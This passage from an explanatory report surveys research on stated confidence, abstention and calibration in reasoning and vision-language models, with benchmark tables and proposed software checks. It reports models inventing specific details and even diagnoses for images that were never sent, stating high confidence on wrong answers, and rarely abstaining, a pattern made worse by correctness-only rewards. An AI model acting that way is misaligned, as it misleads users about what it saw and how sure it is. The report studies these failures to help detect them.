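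To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had the model give its answer and confidence again. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed or rephrased expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it removed the alternatives the model had considered and the steps it had retracted.

| Reasoning available to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
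|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without detours | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Without the detours, ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning at all. AUROC held up better, so even direct reasoning helped the model separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Without expressions of doubt, the model became more overconfident, but its AUROC improved. On TriviaQA, it then gave almost all its answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers it marked 95% were mostly right.

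Explicitly assessing confidence made little difference. A developer might therefore gain more by telling a model to consider other answers than by telling it to think about how sure it is, although this experiment covers only one model.

Two further experiments support the idea that the reasoning text itself improves the stated confidence figures. When Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning off at different points, the reasoning models' confidence was generally more accurate the later they cut it, while the ordinary models showed no consistent improvement. They also gave ordinary models three examples of slow, self-correcting reasoning to imitate. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715, with no change to the model. Making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait," did not reliably help, so more reasoning text was not enough by itself.

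However, the format of the stated confidence matters a great deal. When the models wrote a bare number instead of choosing a labeled band, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on NonambigQA rose from 0.195 to 0.380. The reasoning model's ECE on these questions was no better than the ordinary model's in three of the four pairs tested this way, and clearly worse in one pair. The reasoning model still had the better AUROC in all four. Many uncertainty fields take a bare number, so a developer who uses a reasoning model should also try ten labeled bands.

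### Fewer abstentions on unanswerable questions

Other researchers describe reasoning models as overconfident. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, cite *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as part of the evidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three small models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to math problems. The confidence they stated clustered near the top of the scale for both right and wrong answers.

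This is compatible with the results of Yoon and colleagues, because a reasoning model can be less overconfident than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be badly overconfident. In their tests, R1-Distill-Qwen also rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

The evidence on abstention is harder to reconcile with theirs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some depend on opinion or on events after the model's training. Others lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. For three of the math and science datasets, the researchers deleted everything in a problem except the final question, so a problem about a baker who makes 12 trays of rolls and sells 9 would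 become just "How many trays are left?"

The test counted a response as an abstention if it said "I don't know", expressed enough uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the flaw in the question. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses, and its labels matched human judgments 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama (70 billion parameters) and s1.1 (32 billion), with the non-reasoning models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. They also abstained less often in math and science, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest.

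As s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention on the unanswerable ones stayed level or declined. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

### Can both results be true?

Results for DeepSeek's distilled models fall on both sides of this disagreement. The Qwen version stated its confidence more accurately than its non-reasoning counterpart, while the Llama version abstained less often than its counterpart. Both were distilled from the same larger model, so the disagreement is probably due more to the tests than to the models.

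Yoon and colleagues asked answerable questions and required a confidence figure with each response. Kirichenko and colleagues used unanswerable questions and, in their main test, did not ask about confidence. They found that the reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A confidence field could give models a place to report such doubts in the output.

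There is some support for this, since a system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models. But a confidence field may not help when the model has supplied missing information itself. In one failure that Kirichenko and colleagues show, s1.1 invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. A model that has assumed the baker started with 12 trays may well report high confidence in its subtraction. Neither study settles the question, because neither had models give confidence figures for unanswerable questions.

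Reasoning models can abstain often. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models, but only gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained often on SimpleQA, perhaps because OpenAI trained them differently.

### Why rewarding only right answers makes models overconfident

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems that software can grade, such as math and code. A response scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem.

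Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO gives each attempt a score, called its advantage, by subtracting the average from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores.

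Now suppose each attempt also includes a confidence figure. It is 0.95 for both right attempts and four of the wrong ones, and 0.60 for the other two wrong ones. The total push is 2 × 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about +1.15, for 0.95 and −1.15 for 0.60. The model learns to write 0.95 more often, although only a quarter of its answers were right and 0.60 was the less misleading figure. High confidence is reinforced because it appears more often beside right answers. As Fan and colleagues put it, nothing in the objective "pushes a confident error down", since a wrong answer receives the same penalty whatever confidence comes with it.

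If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problems it always gets wrong, where high confidence misleads most.

Abstaining gets the same reward as a wrong answer. In the example, an attempt that ended with "I can't determine this" would also get a negative advantage, while a lucky guess would get 1.73. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in benchmarks, but here it acts directly on the model. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a matching effect in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages, then got worse after reinforcement learning with this kind of reward.

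Token confidence rises for a related reason. The reward depends only on the total probability that a model gives to right responses, so the model can earn the same reward by putting all of that probability on a single route to a single answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that every optimal solution has this form. Their full proof shows only that such solutions are among the best, since spreading the probability over several right responses would earn the same reward. This concentration does no harm on the training problems, but on a new problem, a model that used to split its attempts between 42 and 48 may now answer 42 almost every time, whether or not 42 is right.

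### What happens to confidence in practice

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on math problems. They report that its average "predicted confidence" rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its positive calibration error, a variant of ECE that covers only the bands where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

At least the second pair of these figures, 0.312 and 0.362, measures token confidence rather than stated confidence. The values match the paper's token-confidence results averaged over five math tests. The text attributes them to one test, AIME 2024, where the paper reports higher values.

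Ma and colleagues don't specify which kind of confidence rose above 0.98, and that figure doesn't fit their main results for AIME 2024. Expected calibration error (ECE) is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE. After training, that sum on AIME 2024 was 0.80 for token confidence and 0.92 for stated confidence. The 0.98 figure may come from easier problems.

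By the paper's formula, positive calibration error can never exceed expected calibration error (ECE), yet after training it was reported as 0.362, while the ECE of token confidence was 0.248. The researchers probably averaged only over the confidence bands where the model was overconfident. If so, the remaining overconfidence was more severe, even though the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all answers had shrunk.

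After training, the positive calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532, which left it almost useless for finding errors. But in Fan and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC of stated confidence on math rose from 0.644 to 0.775 after the same kind of training.

Three studies trained Qwen3-8B with rewards only for right answers and measured its stated confidence before and after training. The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident in every confidence band. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on that average.

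| Study and test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, math | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 89.9% → 94.6% |
| Fan and colleagues, math | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 91.1% → 90.5% |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.418 → 0.182 | 87.3% → 76.3% |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, math | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 | 93.7% → 95.7% |
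| The same study, general questions | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 | 92.3% → 95.4% |

Except on code, the model's stated confidence apparently began at around 90% and stayed there or rose slightly, so ECE depended mostly on accuracy. ECE fell on math, which the training covered, because accuracy rose toward the stated confidence. On general questions, which the training did not cover, accuracy slipped and ECE rose. Code was an exception, but ECE there varied a lot between Fan and colleagues' three training runs.

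Training a model only on whether its answers are correct doesn't always make its stated confidence less accurate. The risk is greatest when a developer uses the model for work unlike its training problems, such as reading invoices, because it may still state 95% confidence when fewer than 95% of those answers are correct.

This also helps explain why Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning makes stated confidence more reliable. They varied how much a model could reason, while these studies changed the model's training. Ma and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode off, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of long reasoning. Training can raise a model's confidence in general while a chain of thought that considers alternatives lowers it on a particular question.

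### Does the figure depend on the reasoning?

Better calibration on average doesn't prove that a confidence figure reflects the reasoning before it. Suppose a model writes "wait, that digit could be an 8" and then reports 90% confidence. It might have taken that doubt into account, or it might give 90% for every question of that type.

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments to test this in vision-language models. Each response had a description of the image, a chain of reasoning, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. They mainly tested Qwen3-VL-4B and VL-Calibration-4B, a version with extra training to make its confidence accurate.

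The researchers replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with alternatives and measured how much the model's probabilities for the eleven possible confidence figures changed. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, and treated anything up to 0.1 as nearly no change. The ranges in the table cover four sets of visual math problems.

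| Part replaced | Nearly no change, Qwen3-VL-4B | Nearly no change, VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. The instructions for writing the alternatives asked for a different description that still fitted the image, or a different method that led to the same answer. If the new version is as good as the old one, confidence should stay the same. The last row is more troubling because two different answers to a math problem can't normally both be right. Seo and colleagues found that confidence barely depended on the answer in text models, and this row extends that finding to vision-language models.

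Yang and colleagues next blocked the model's access to 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its reasoning while it stated its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as the hidden share grew to 75%, then rose when they hid all the reasoning.

They read this as a sign that the model makes no meaningful use of its reasoning. But hiding a random 75% of the tokens leaves disconnected fragments, which might lower confidence more than having no reasoning at all. In the ordinary models, hiding all the reasoning still lowered average confidence, by 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for the 8-billion-parameter model. It raised average confidence only in the VL-Calibration models, by less than 0.02.

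The third experiment tested whether the models' own hesitations, such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake", affected their confidence. At least one hesitation appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's responses and 57.2% of VL-Calibration-4B's. The researchers cut the reasoning just before a hesitation and again at the end of the sentence containing it, kept the final answer the same, and compared the confidence at the two points.

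Confidence changed by at most 0.02 after 78.5% of hesitations in Qwen3-VL-4B, compared with 49.0% in VL-Calibration-4B. Neither model generally became less confident after a hesitation. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B hesitated six times, then gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10.

A hesitation shouldn't always lower confidence, because a model that rechecks a sum and gets the same result has reason to be more confident. But the second cut usually came before the model could have finished rechecking. If confidence depended on expressed doubt, it should have fallen at that point, at least on average.

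### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

Yang and colleagues used these experiments to define the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS). They use "trajectory" to mean everything the model writes before stating its confidence. The score has two versions, both of which use the model's average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

TGS-self is a model's average confidence with its own reasoning visible minus its average confidence with all of that reasoning hidden. If a model reports 0.80 on average with its reasoning visible and 0.74 with it hidden, TGS-self is 0.06. A score near zero means the reasoning makes little difference to confidence on average, and a negative score means the model is more confident on average when its reasoning is hidden.

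TGS-pair is confidence after a good response minus confidence after a response with one planted error. The error can be a false detail in the description, a mistake in the reasoning that leaves the final answer unchanged, or a wrong answer. If confidence is 0.85 for the good response and 0.80 for the flawed one, TGS-pair is 0.05. The researchers average it over the three kinds of error.

The table shows averages over ten benchmarks, most of them in visual math.

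| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration-4B | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration-8B | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

VL-Calibration has far better expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC than the ordinary models but does slightly worse on both versions of TGS. The −0.012 result is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. All four models' confidence fell by less than 0.09 on average when a response contained a planted error. False details in the image description had the least effect.

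A model can get a low ECE without basing its stated confidence on its reasoning. Confidence based only on how hard each question is can be perfectly calibrated, as in the simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Suppose a model states 0.9 for every easy question and gets 90% of them right, and states 0.4 for every hard one and gets 40% right. Its ECE is zero, but both versions of TGS are also zero, because neither hiding the reasoning nor planting an error in it changes the stated confidence.

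Such a figure is still useful for deciding which answers in a mixed batch to review first, and VL-Calibration is clearly better for that than the ordinary models. But the figure can't show which of two attempts at the same question went wrong.

A low TGS-pair doesn't prove that a model ignores its reasoning, either. The planted errors in descriptions and reasoning typically changed less than 2% of the words, and a model that takes every word into account could still miss them. When Yang and colleagues had another model, InternVL3.5-8B, pick the flawed version in each pair, it was right only 72% to 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. TGS-pair therefore measures both how well a model spots mistakes and how much it lowers its confidence because of them.

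### Larger and more capable models

Yang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Yoon and colleagues, who found that R1-Distill-Qwen became more overconfident when they removed its expressions of doubt. That model has about 32 billion parameters and writes long chains of thought by design. Yang and colleagues tested models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, including InternVL3.5-8B, whose scores were similarly low. Their ordinary Qwen3-VL-4B expressed no hesitation in more than three-quarters of its responses. Yoon and colleagues also found that reasoning models' calibration advantage grew with size. Larger reasoning models may therefore make more use of their doubts, but confirming this would require an experiment that varied only model size.

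None of these experiments covers the leading closed models of 2026. The studies of correctness-only training used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the closed models in AbstentionBench date from 2024. Hiding reasoning from a model requires access to its internals, so only the companies that run closed models can measure TGS-self on them. Any developer can measure a version of TGS-pair by extending Kim and Kang's supplied-answer test to worked solutions and having the model rate each solution with and without one planted error.

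## Do vision models say so when they cannot see?

Vision-language models often describe images they can't make out or that were never sent, without expressing doubt. Telling them to admit when they can't see an image helps some models but makes others nearly useless, so developers also need checks that don't depend on the model's judgment.

An error about an image can start in perception or in reasoning. Suppose a model is asked how much sales rose between March and April on a bar chart. The bars show 40 and 55, so the answer is 15. The model could answer 25 because it misread the second bar as 65, or because it read both bars correctly but subtracted incorrectly. A single confidence figure has to cover both steps, and if the model misread the bar but subtracted correctly, the arithmetic gives no reason for doubt.

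Expectations learned from text add to the problem. Developers commonly build vision-language models on top of language models, which have already learned what receipts, charts and medical reports usually contain. Given a blurred taxi receipt, a model can supply a likely total without reading any digits. Researchers can test how much models rely on these expectations by removing the image.

### Questions about images that nobody sent

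For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models as plain text. The set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, license plates, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. One is about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray". If a question could be mistaken for a general knowledge question, such as one about the phase of the moon, the researchers added "Answer based on the image."

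A mirage is a response that describes a missing image without mentioning that it is missing or expressing any uncertainty. The frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas license plate as BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both listed the features that supposedly identified it.

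The rate rose to 90–100% for most models when the researchers added a common evaluation prompt with the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." A developer might well add that sentence to prevent hallucination, but it also implies that an image is present.

The line "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect. Without it, the companies' chat apps noticed a missing image more often than the same models did through developer interfaces, which suggests that the apps have extra safeguards. When the line was added, the apps did about as badly as the developer interfaces. Software that adds such a line should therefore count the files in the request, not the files the user was supposed to upload.

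Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations, which they define as invented details about a real input. Under the wider definition of hallucination, a mirage is a hallucination about an image the model never received.

The exact rates call for some caution. GPT-5 judged the responses, and its instructions referred to any uncertainty in one place and only to a missing image in another, so it could have counted a vaguely hedged response either way. The models tested also date from 2025. Some newer ones abstain much more readily on the text questions in AA-Omniscience, but that doesn't show that they notice when an image is missing.

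### Invented diagnoses

The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, again without sending one. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them. The most frequent diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

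The prompt in this experiment falsely stated that one image was attached. The results therefore show what the model invents when misled, but not how often a forgotten upload leads to a diagnosis. A medical app could still mislead a model in the same way by reporting an attachment that failed to upload.

Repeated sampling might expose some mirages. Two Gemini models transcribed the same nonexistent note, one as a reminder about milk and the other as an apology. If a single model's inventions vary as much from run to run, its answers will rarely agree. Repeated sampling would help less with melanoma, which Gemini 3 Pro named so often that several runs could agree by chance.

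### Right answers without looking

A model can also correctly answer questions about an image it never received. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the pictures. Without the pictures, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

Part of this is luck, since guessing is right half the time on yes-or-no questions and a quarter of the time on questions with four options. The paper also claims that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Its own counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. On a set of medical questions, for example, the model got 37.9% right without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

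The questions nevertheless contain many clues to their answers. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same source, it beat the leading vision models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

In any test of confidence on image questions, well-calibrated figures may only reflect how easy the questions are to guess without the image. A developer would learn little from them about the model's confidence on blurred receipts, where the digits can't be guessed from the question.

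The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests they compared. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2. They suggest that a model told the image is missing guesses cautiously from the obvious clues, while a model that proceeds as if it had the image also uses subtler patterns in the questions. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and concerns accuracy. Because the prompt asked for an answer anyway, the results don't show that GPT-5.1 admitted more doubt.

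### Missing images in system cards

In its own missing-image test, OpenAI removes the pictures from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and measures how often a model answers anyway. The test goes back at least to the launch of GPT-5, when it appeared on a slide that PC Gamer criticized for its badly drawn bars.

Developers report safety tests of a new model in a system card. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two later models. Lower figures are better.

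| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Deception in real ChatGPT conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI explains that when a strict format instruction, such as "Only output an integer", conflicted with abstaining, GPT-5.2 followed the format. This accounts for much of the increase but not all, since the rate also rose by 20 points with the lenient format. GPT-5.1 had been equally likely to answer with either format.

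The strict format gives the model no way to report that the image is missing. A required slot with no empty option causes the same problem, and in Usman's experiment GPT-5.5 filled such a slot with an invented reaction every time. A developer who asks for "only a number" from an image should also specify what to return if there is no image.

The last row of the table shows why broad averages can mislead. Deception in real conversations fell by almost four-fifths between the two models, while this failure became much more common.

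The figures can't be compared directly with the mirage rates, because OpenAI counts any attempt at an answer, while the mirage rates exclude clearly hedged responses. They also don't cover later models. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated deception by having the new model rewrite replies from real conversations, and its safety tests don't include the test with missing charts. The card does mention a related weakness in health conversations, where GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for information that might be missing.

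Newer models may or may not have solved this problem. Developers can test their own application by sending about 50 typical requests with the images removed and counting how many the model still answers.

### When the picture gets worse

Images are more often blurred, dark or partly covered than missing, and a model's confidence should fall along with its accuracy on them. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens by adding more and more noise to the parts of images that held the key information. Accuracy dropped sharply, but average confidence stayed almost level.

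This confidence is a kind of token confidence, which the researchers calculated from the models' probabilities, although one caption calls it "self-reported". At each step, they take the few tokens that the model considers most likely, average the logarithms of their probabilities and reverse the sign. Two tokens at 0.99 and 0.01 give (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31, while two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.69, so a higher score means greater certainty. The paper states the opposite at one point, but its formula and training method only make sense this way round. The confidence of a response is the average score over all its tokens.

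That average may partly explain why confidence hardly changed. Most tokens in a worked solution are ordinary words and arithmetic, which stay predictable even if the model can't read an angle in the diagram. In JSON, brackets and field names hide doubt about a stained digit in the same way. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's stated confidence, or its token confidence for the misread number alone, would also have stayed level.

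Du and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions, each with a clean and a noisy copy of the image. They rewarded the model for right answers, for being more confident with the clean copy than with the noisy one, and for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. After training, noise lowered its confidence score by 1.39, compared with 0.32 before, and covering part of the image lowered it by 1.13, compared with 0.24 before.

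The model had become more sensitive to bad images, but its confidence was still a poor guide to its accuracy. On clean images from a visual math test, ECE fell only from 0.646 to 0.622, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.59.

### Stated confidence in pictures and in text

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of vision-language models. It compared ordinary models, models that reason in text, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, that can also use images in their reasoning.

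The table gives the ECE of seven models. MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects and MathVision covers visual math. IsoBench presents the same problem as a picture or as text, for example a function as a graph or as an equation.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MathVision | IsoBench, pictures | IsoBench, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasons with images) | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini (reasons with images) | 0.174 | 0.327 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
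| o1 (reasons in text) | 0.245 | 0.447 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking (reasons in text) | 0.433 | 0.598 | 0.462 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct | 0.492 | 0.612 | 0.411 | 0.372 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.321 | 0.535 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.392 | 0.580 | 0.431 | 0.200 |

The last two columns are the most informative because they compare the same problems given as text and as pictures. Every model except o3 was worse calibrated with pictures. The difference was largest in math, where Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with pictures. The models' stated confidence doesn't reflect their trouble with perception. Xuan and colleagues explain that models solve fewer of the problems when they come as pictures but often still state high confidence.

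Calibration also got worse when the researchers put the whole question inside the image instead of typing it in the prompt. Even o3 and o4-mini became less accurate and less well calibrated. Developers who work with screenshots or printed forms may therefore get better results by typing out the question.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration. Accuracy alone can't explain o3's lead in calibration, since it got 73.7% right on MMMU-Pro against 70.4% for o1, but its ECE was about a fifth of o1's. However, the only two models that reason with images are closed models from one company, and they may differ from the rest in many other ways. On another math test, MathVista, o4-mini had an ECE of 0.388, not far below the 0.418 of the much weaker Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Reasoning in text had mixed effects, as seen in the two Kimi models.

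The study reports ECE but not AUROC. It therefore leaves open whether o3's confidence figures would help a reviewer find its wrong answers.

### Rating the picture first

Xuan and colleagues also tried to make a model's stated confidence reflect how well it can see the image, using a method they call Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting. In the first turn, the model describes the image and states its confidence in the description. In the second, it solves the problem and states its confidence in the answer, taking the first figure into account. For the garage invoice, the model would report that it can barely read the total before extracting it.

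On the IsoBench pictures, the method lowered ECE from 0.467 to 0.424 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 0.431 to 0.365 for the 72B version. Part of the improvement came from better answers. The larger model's accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points, which alone would lower its ECE by 0.033, half of its total reduction, if the model was overconfident throughout.

A simpler two-turn method, in which the model answers and then rates its answer, scored 0.436 and 0.402. Describing the image first was therefore only slightly better than asking for confidence in a separate turn, and the larger model's stated confidence was still off by more than 36 points on average.

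An image description helps only if the model uses it. Yang and colleagues found that planting a false detail in the description barely changed the confidence that small vision-language models stated. Still, asking for separate scores for legibility and for the answer helps a reviewer decide whether to request a better scan or check the calculation.

### Telling the model that it may not be able to answer

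The most direct remedy is to prompt the model to say when it can't answer a question about an image. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) compared such a prompt with its own method, which makes models abstain by adjusting their activations. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if a key object was missing, the question made no sense or the answer required knowledge that the image didn't contain. It also included the instruction "Do not guess or hallucinate an answer."

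They tested two small models, LLaVA 1.6 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5-2B, on multiple-choice questions that always included an option to abstain. One test, UNK-VQA, makes questions unanswerable by altering the question or the image. The other, MM-UPD, pairs each answerable question with a version that is unanswerable in one of three ways. The table shows results with and without the prompt.

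| Model and test | Answerable questions, right | Unanswerable questions, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, UNK-VQA | 37.5% → 6.1% | 33.2% → 93.8% |
| LLaVA, MM-UPD, right option removed | 81.1% → 75.7% | 32.3% → 56.1% |
| LLaVA, MM-UPD, options don't fit the question | 78.8% → 73.8% | 65.3% → 87.2% |
| LLaVA, MM-UPD, question doesn't fit the image | 76.3% → 63.0% | 78.1% → 97.1% |
| Qwen, UNK-VQA | 43.4% → 43.0% | 12.6% → 16.4% |
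| Qwen, MM-UPD, right option removed | 88.3% → 87.9% | 46.9% → 49.9% |
| Qwen, MM-UPD, options don't fit the question | 85.5% → 85.3% | 65.1% → 82.6% |
| Qwen, MM-UPD, question doesn't fit the image | 86.8% → 86.0% | 44.2% → 63.0% |

On UNK-VQA, the same prompt made LLaVA abstain on almost every question but hardly affected Qwen. Text models varied just as much in their response to the plain instruction that Zong and colleagues tested.

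Hasanov and colleagues describe the prompt as a coarse control that makes a model more cautious on answerable and unanswerable questions alike. That fits LLaVA, but Qwen was more selective on MM-UPD. For two of the three kinds of unanswerable question, Qwen abstained 17 to 19 points more often and lost less than one point of accuracy on the answerable versions. It improved least when the right option was missing, a problem that the prompt didn't mention. Developers might therefore get better results by listing in the prompt the problems that occur in practice, such as glare, a cropped edge or a missing page, although these tests didn't include any of them.

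The study also allows a rare direct comparison between a stated-uncertainty prompt and a confidence figure. In one version, the researchers showed the model its answer, asked for its confidence from 0 to 100, and treated answers below a cutoff as abstentions. In another, they applied a cutoff to token confidence instead. They tuned both cutoffs on separate questions. The table gives the share of MM-UPD pairs in which the model answered the answerable version correctly and abstained on the unanswerable one, averaged over the three kinds.

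| Method | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 40.0% | 37.0% |
| Prompt to abstain | 46.8% | 46.3% |
| Cutoff on token confidence | 48.1% | 54.1% |

The models' stated confidence did almost nothing to help catch questions that the image couldn't answer. The prompt to admit uncertainty did much better and needed no tuning. Token confidence was clearly best for Qwen, but for LLaVA its lead over the prompt was small enough to be chance. Larger models may state more useful confidence figures, as o3 did in the tests by Xuan and colleagues, but developers have little reason to rely on a confidence field with a small vision model.

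### What software can check by itself

The software that sends a request can check for images itself by counting the files and confirming that each one opens, and it can stop before calling the model if something is wrong. An "image_received" field filled in by the model can't replace this check, because a model that describes a nonexistent X-ray could just as easily write "true".

It therefore makes sense to keep the slots that software fills apart from those that the model fills. For the garage invoice, the stored record might look like this:

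```
{
  "software": {
    "images_sent": 1,
    "width": 1240,
    "height": 1754,
    "code_printed": "4071"
  },
  "model": {
    "code_read": "4071",
    "total": null,
    "status": "unreadable"
  }
}
```

Software can check that the image reached the model, and not just the provider, by printing a random four-digit number in the page's margin before sending it and including a field for that number in the schema. A model that didn't receive the page has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the number. None of the studies above tested this check. A match proves only that the model could read the margin, so it might still have guessed the stained total.

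Software can also partly judge legibility. It can reject images that are too small or blurred, and it can run OCR, whose confidence scores helped find wrong values in Kumar's invoice experiment. The status slot should still offer "no_image" as well as "unreadable", so that a model that detects a problem can report it without breaking the format.

Another check is to send the same request without the image and compare the answers. Asadi and colleagues propose this because a model whose answers don't change isn't basing them on the image. They report that a system for heart images that made such comparisons, along with other checks, reduced its mirage rate to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy. The comparison requires at least one extra call, and a match doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. Most chest X-rays in a routine screening program are normal, so a model could answer "normal"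 both times and be right. Still, a doctor would have good reason to look at the X-ray before relying on an answer the model also gave without it.

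## Can training make stated uncertainty accurate?

Training can make stated confidence much more accurate, at least in small models on questions like those they trained on. This works only if the reward depends on the stated confidence as well as the answer. Part of the improvement usually disappears on unfamiliar tasks.

### A reward that favors the true probability

If a model states a probability *p* that its answer is right, it scores 2*p* − *p*² when the answer is right and −*p*² when it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 0.2, a right answer scores 0.36 and a wrong one scores −0.04.

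If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*qp* − *p*².

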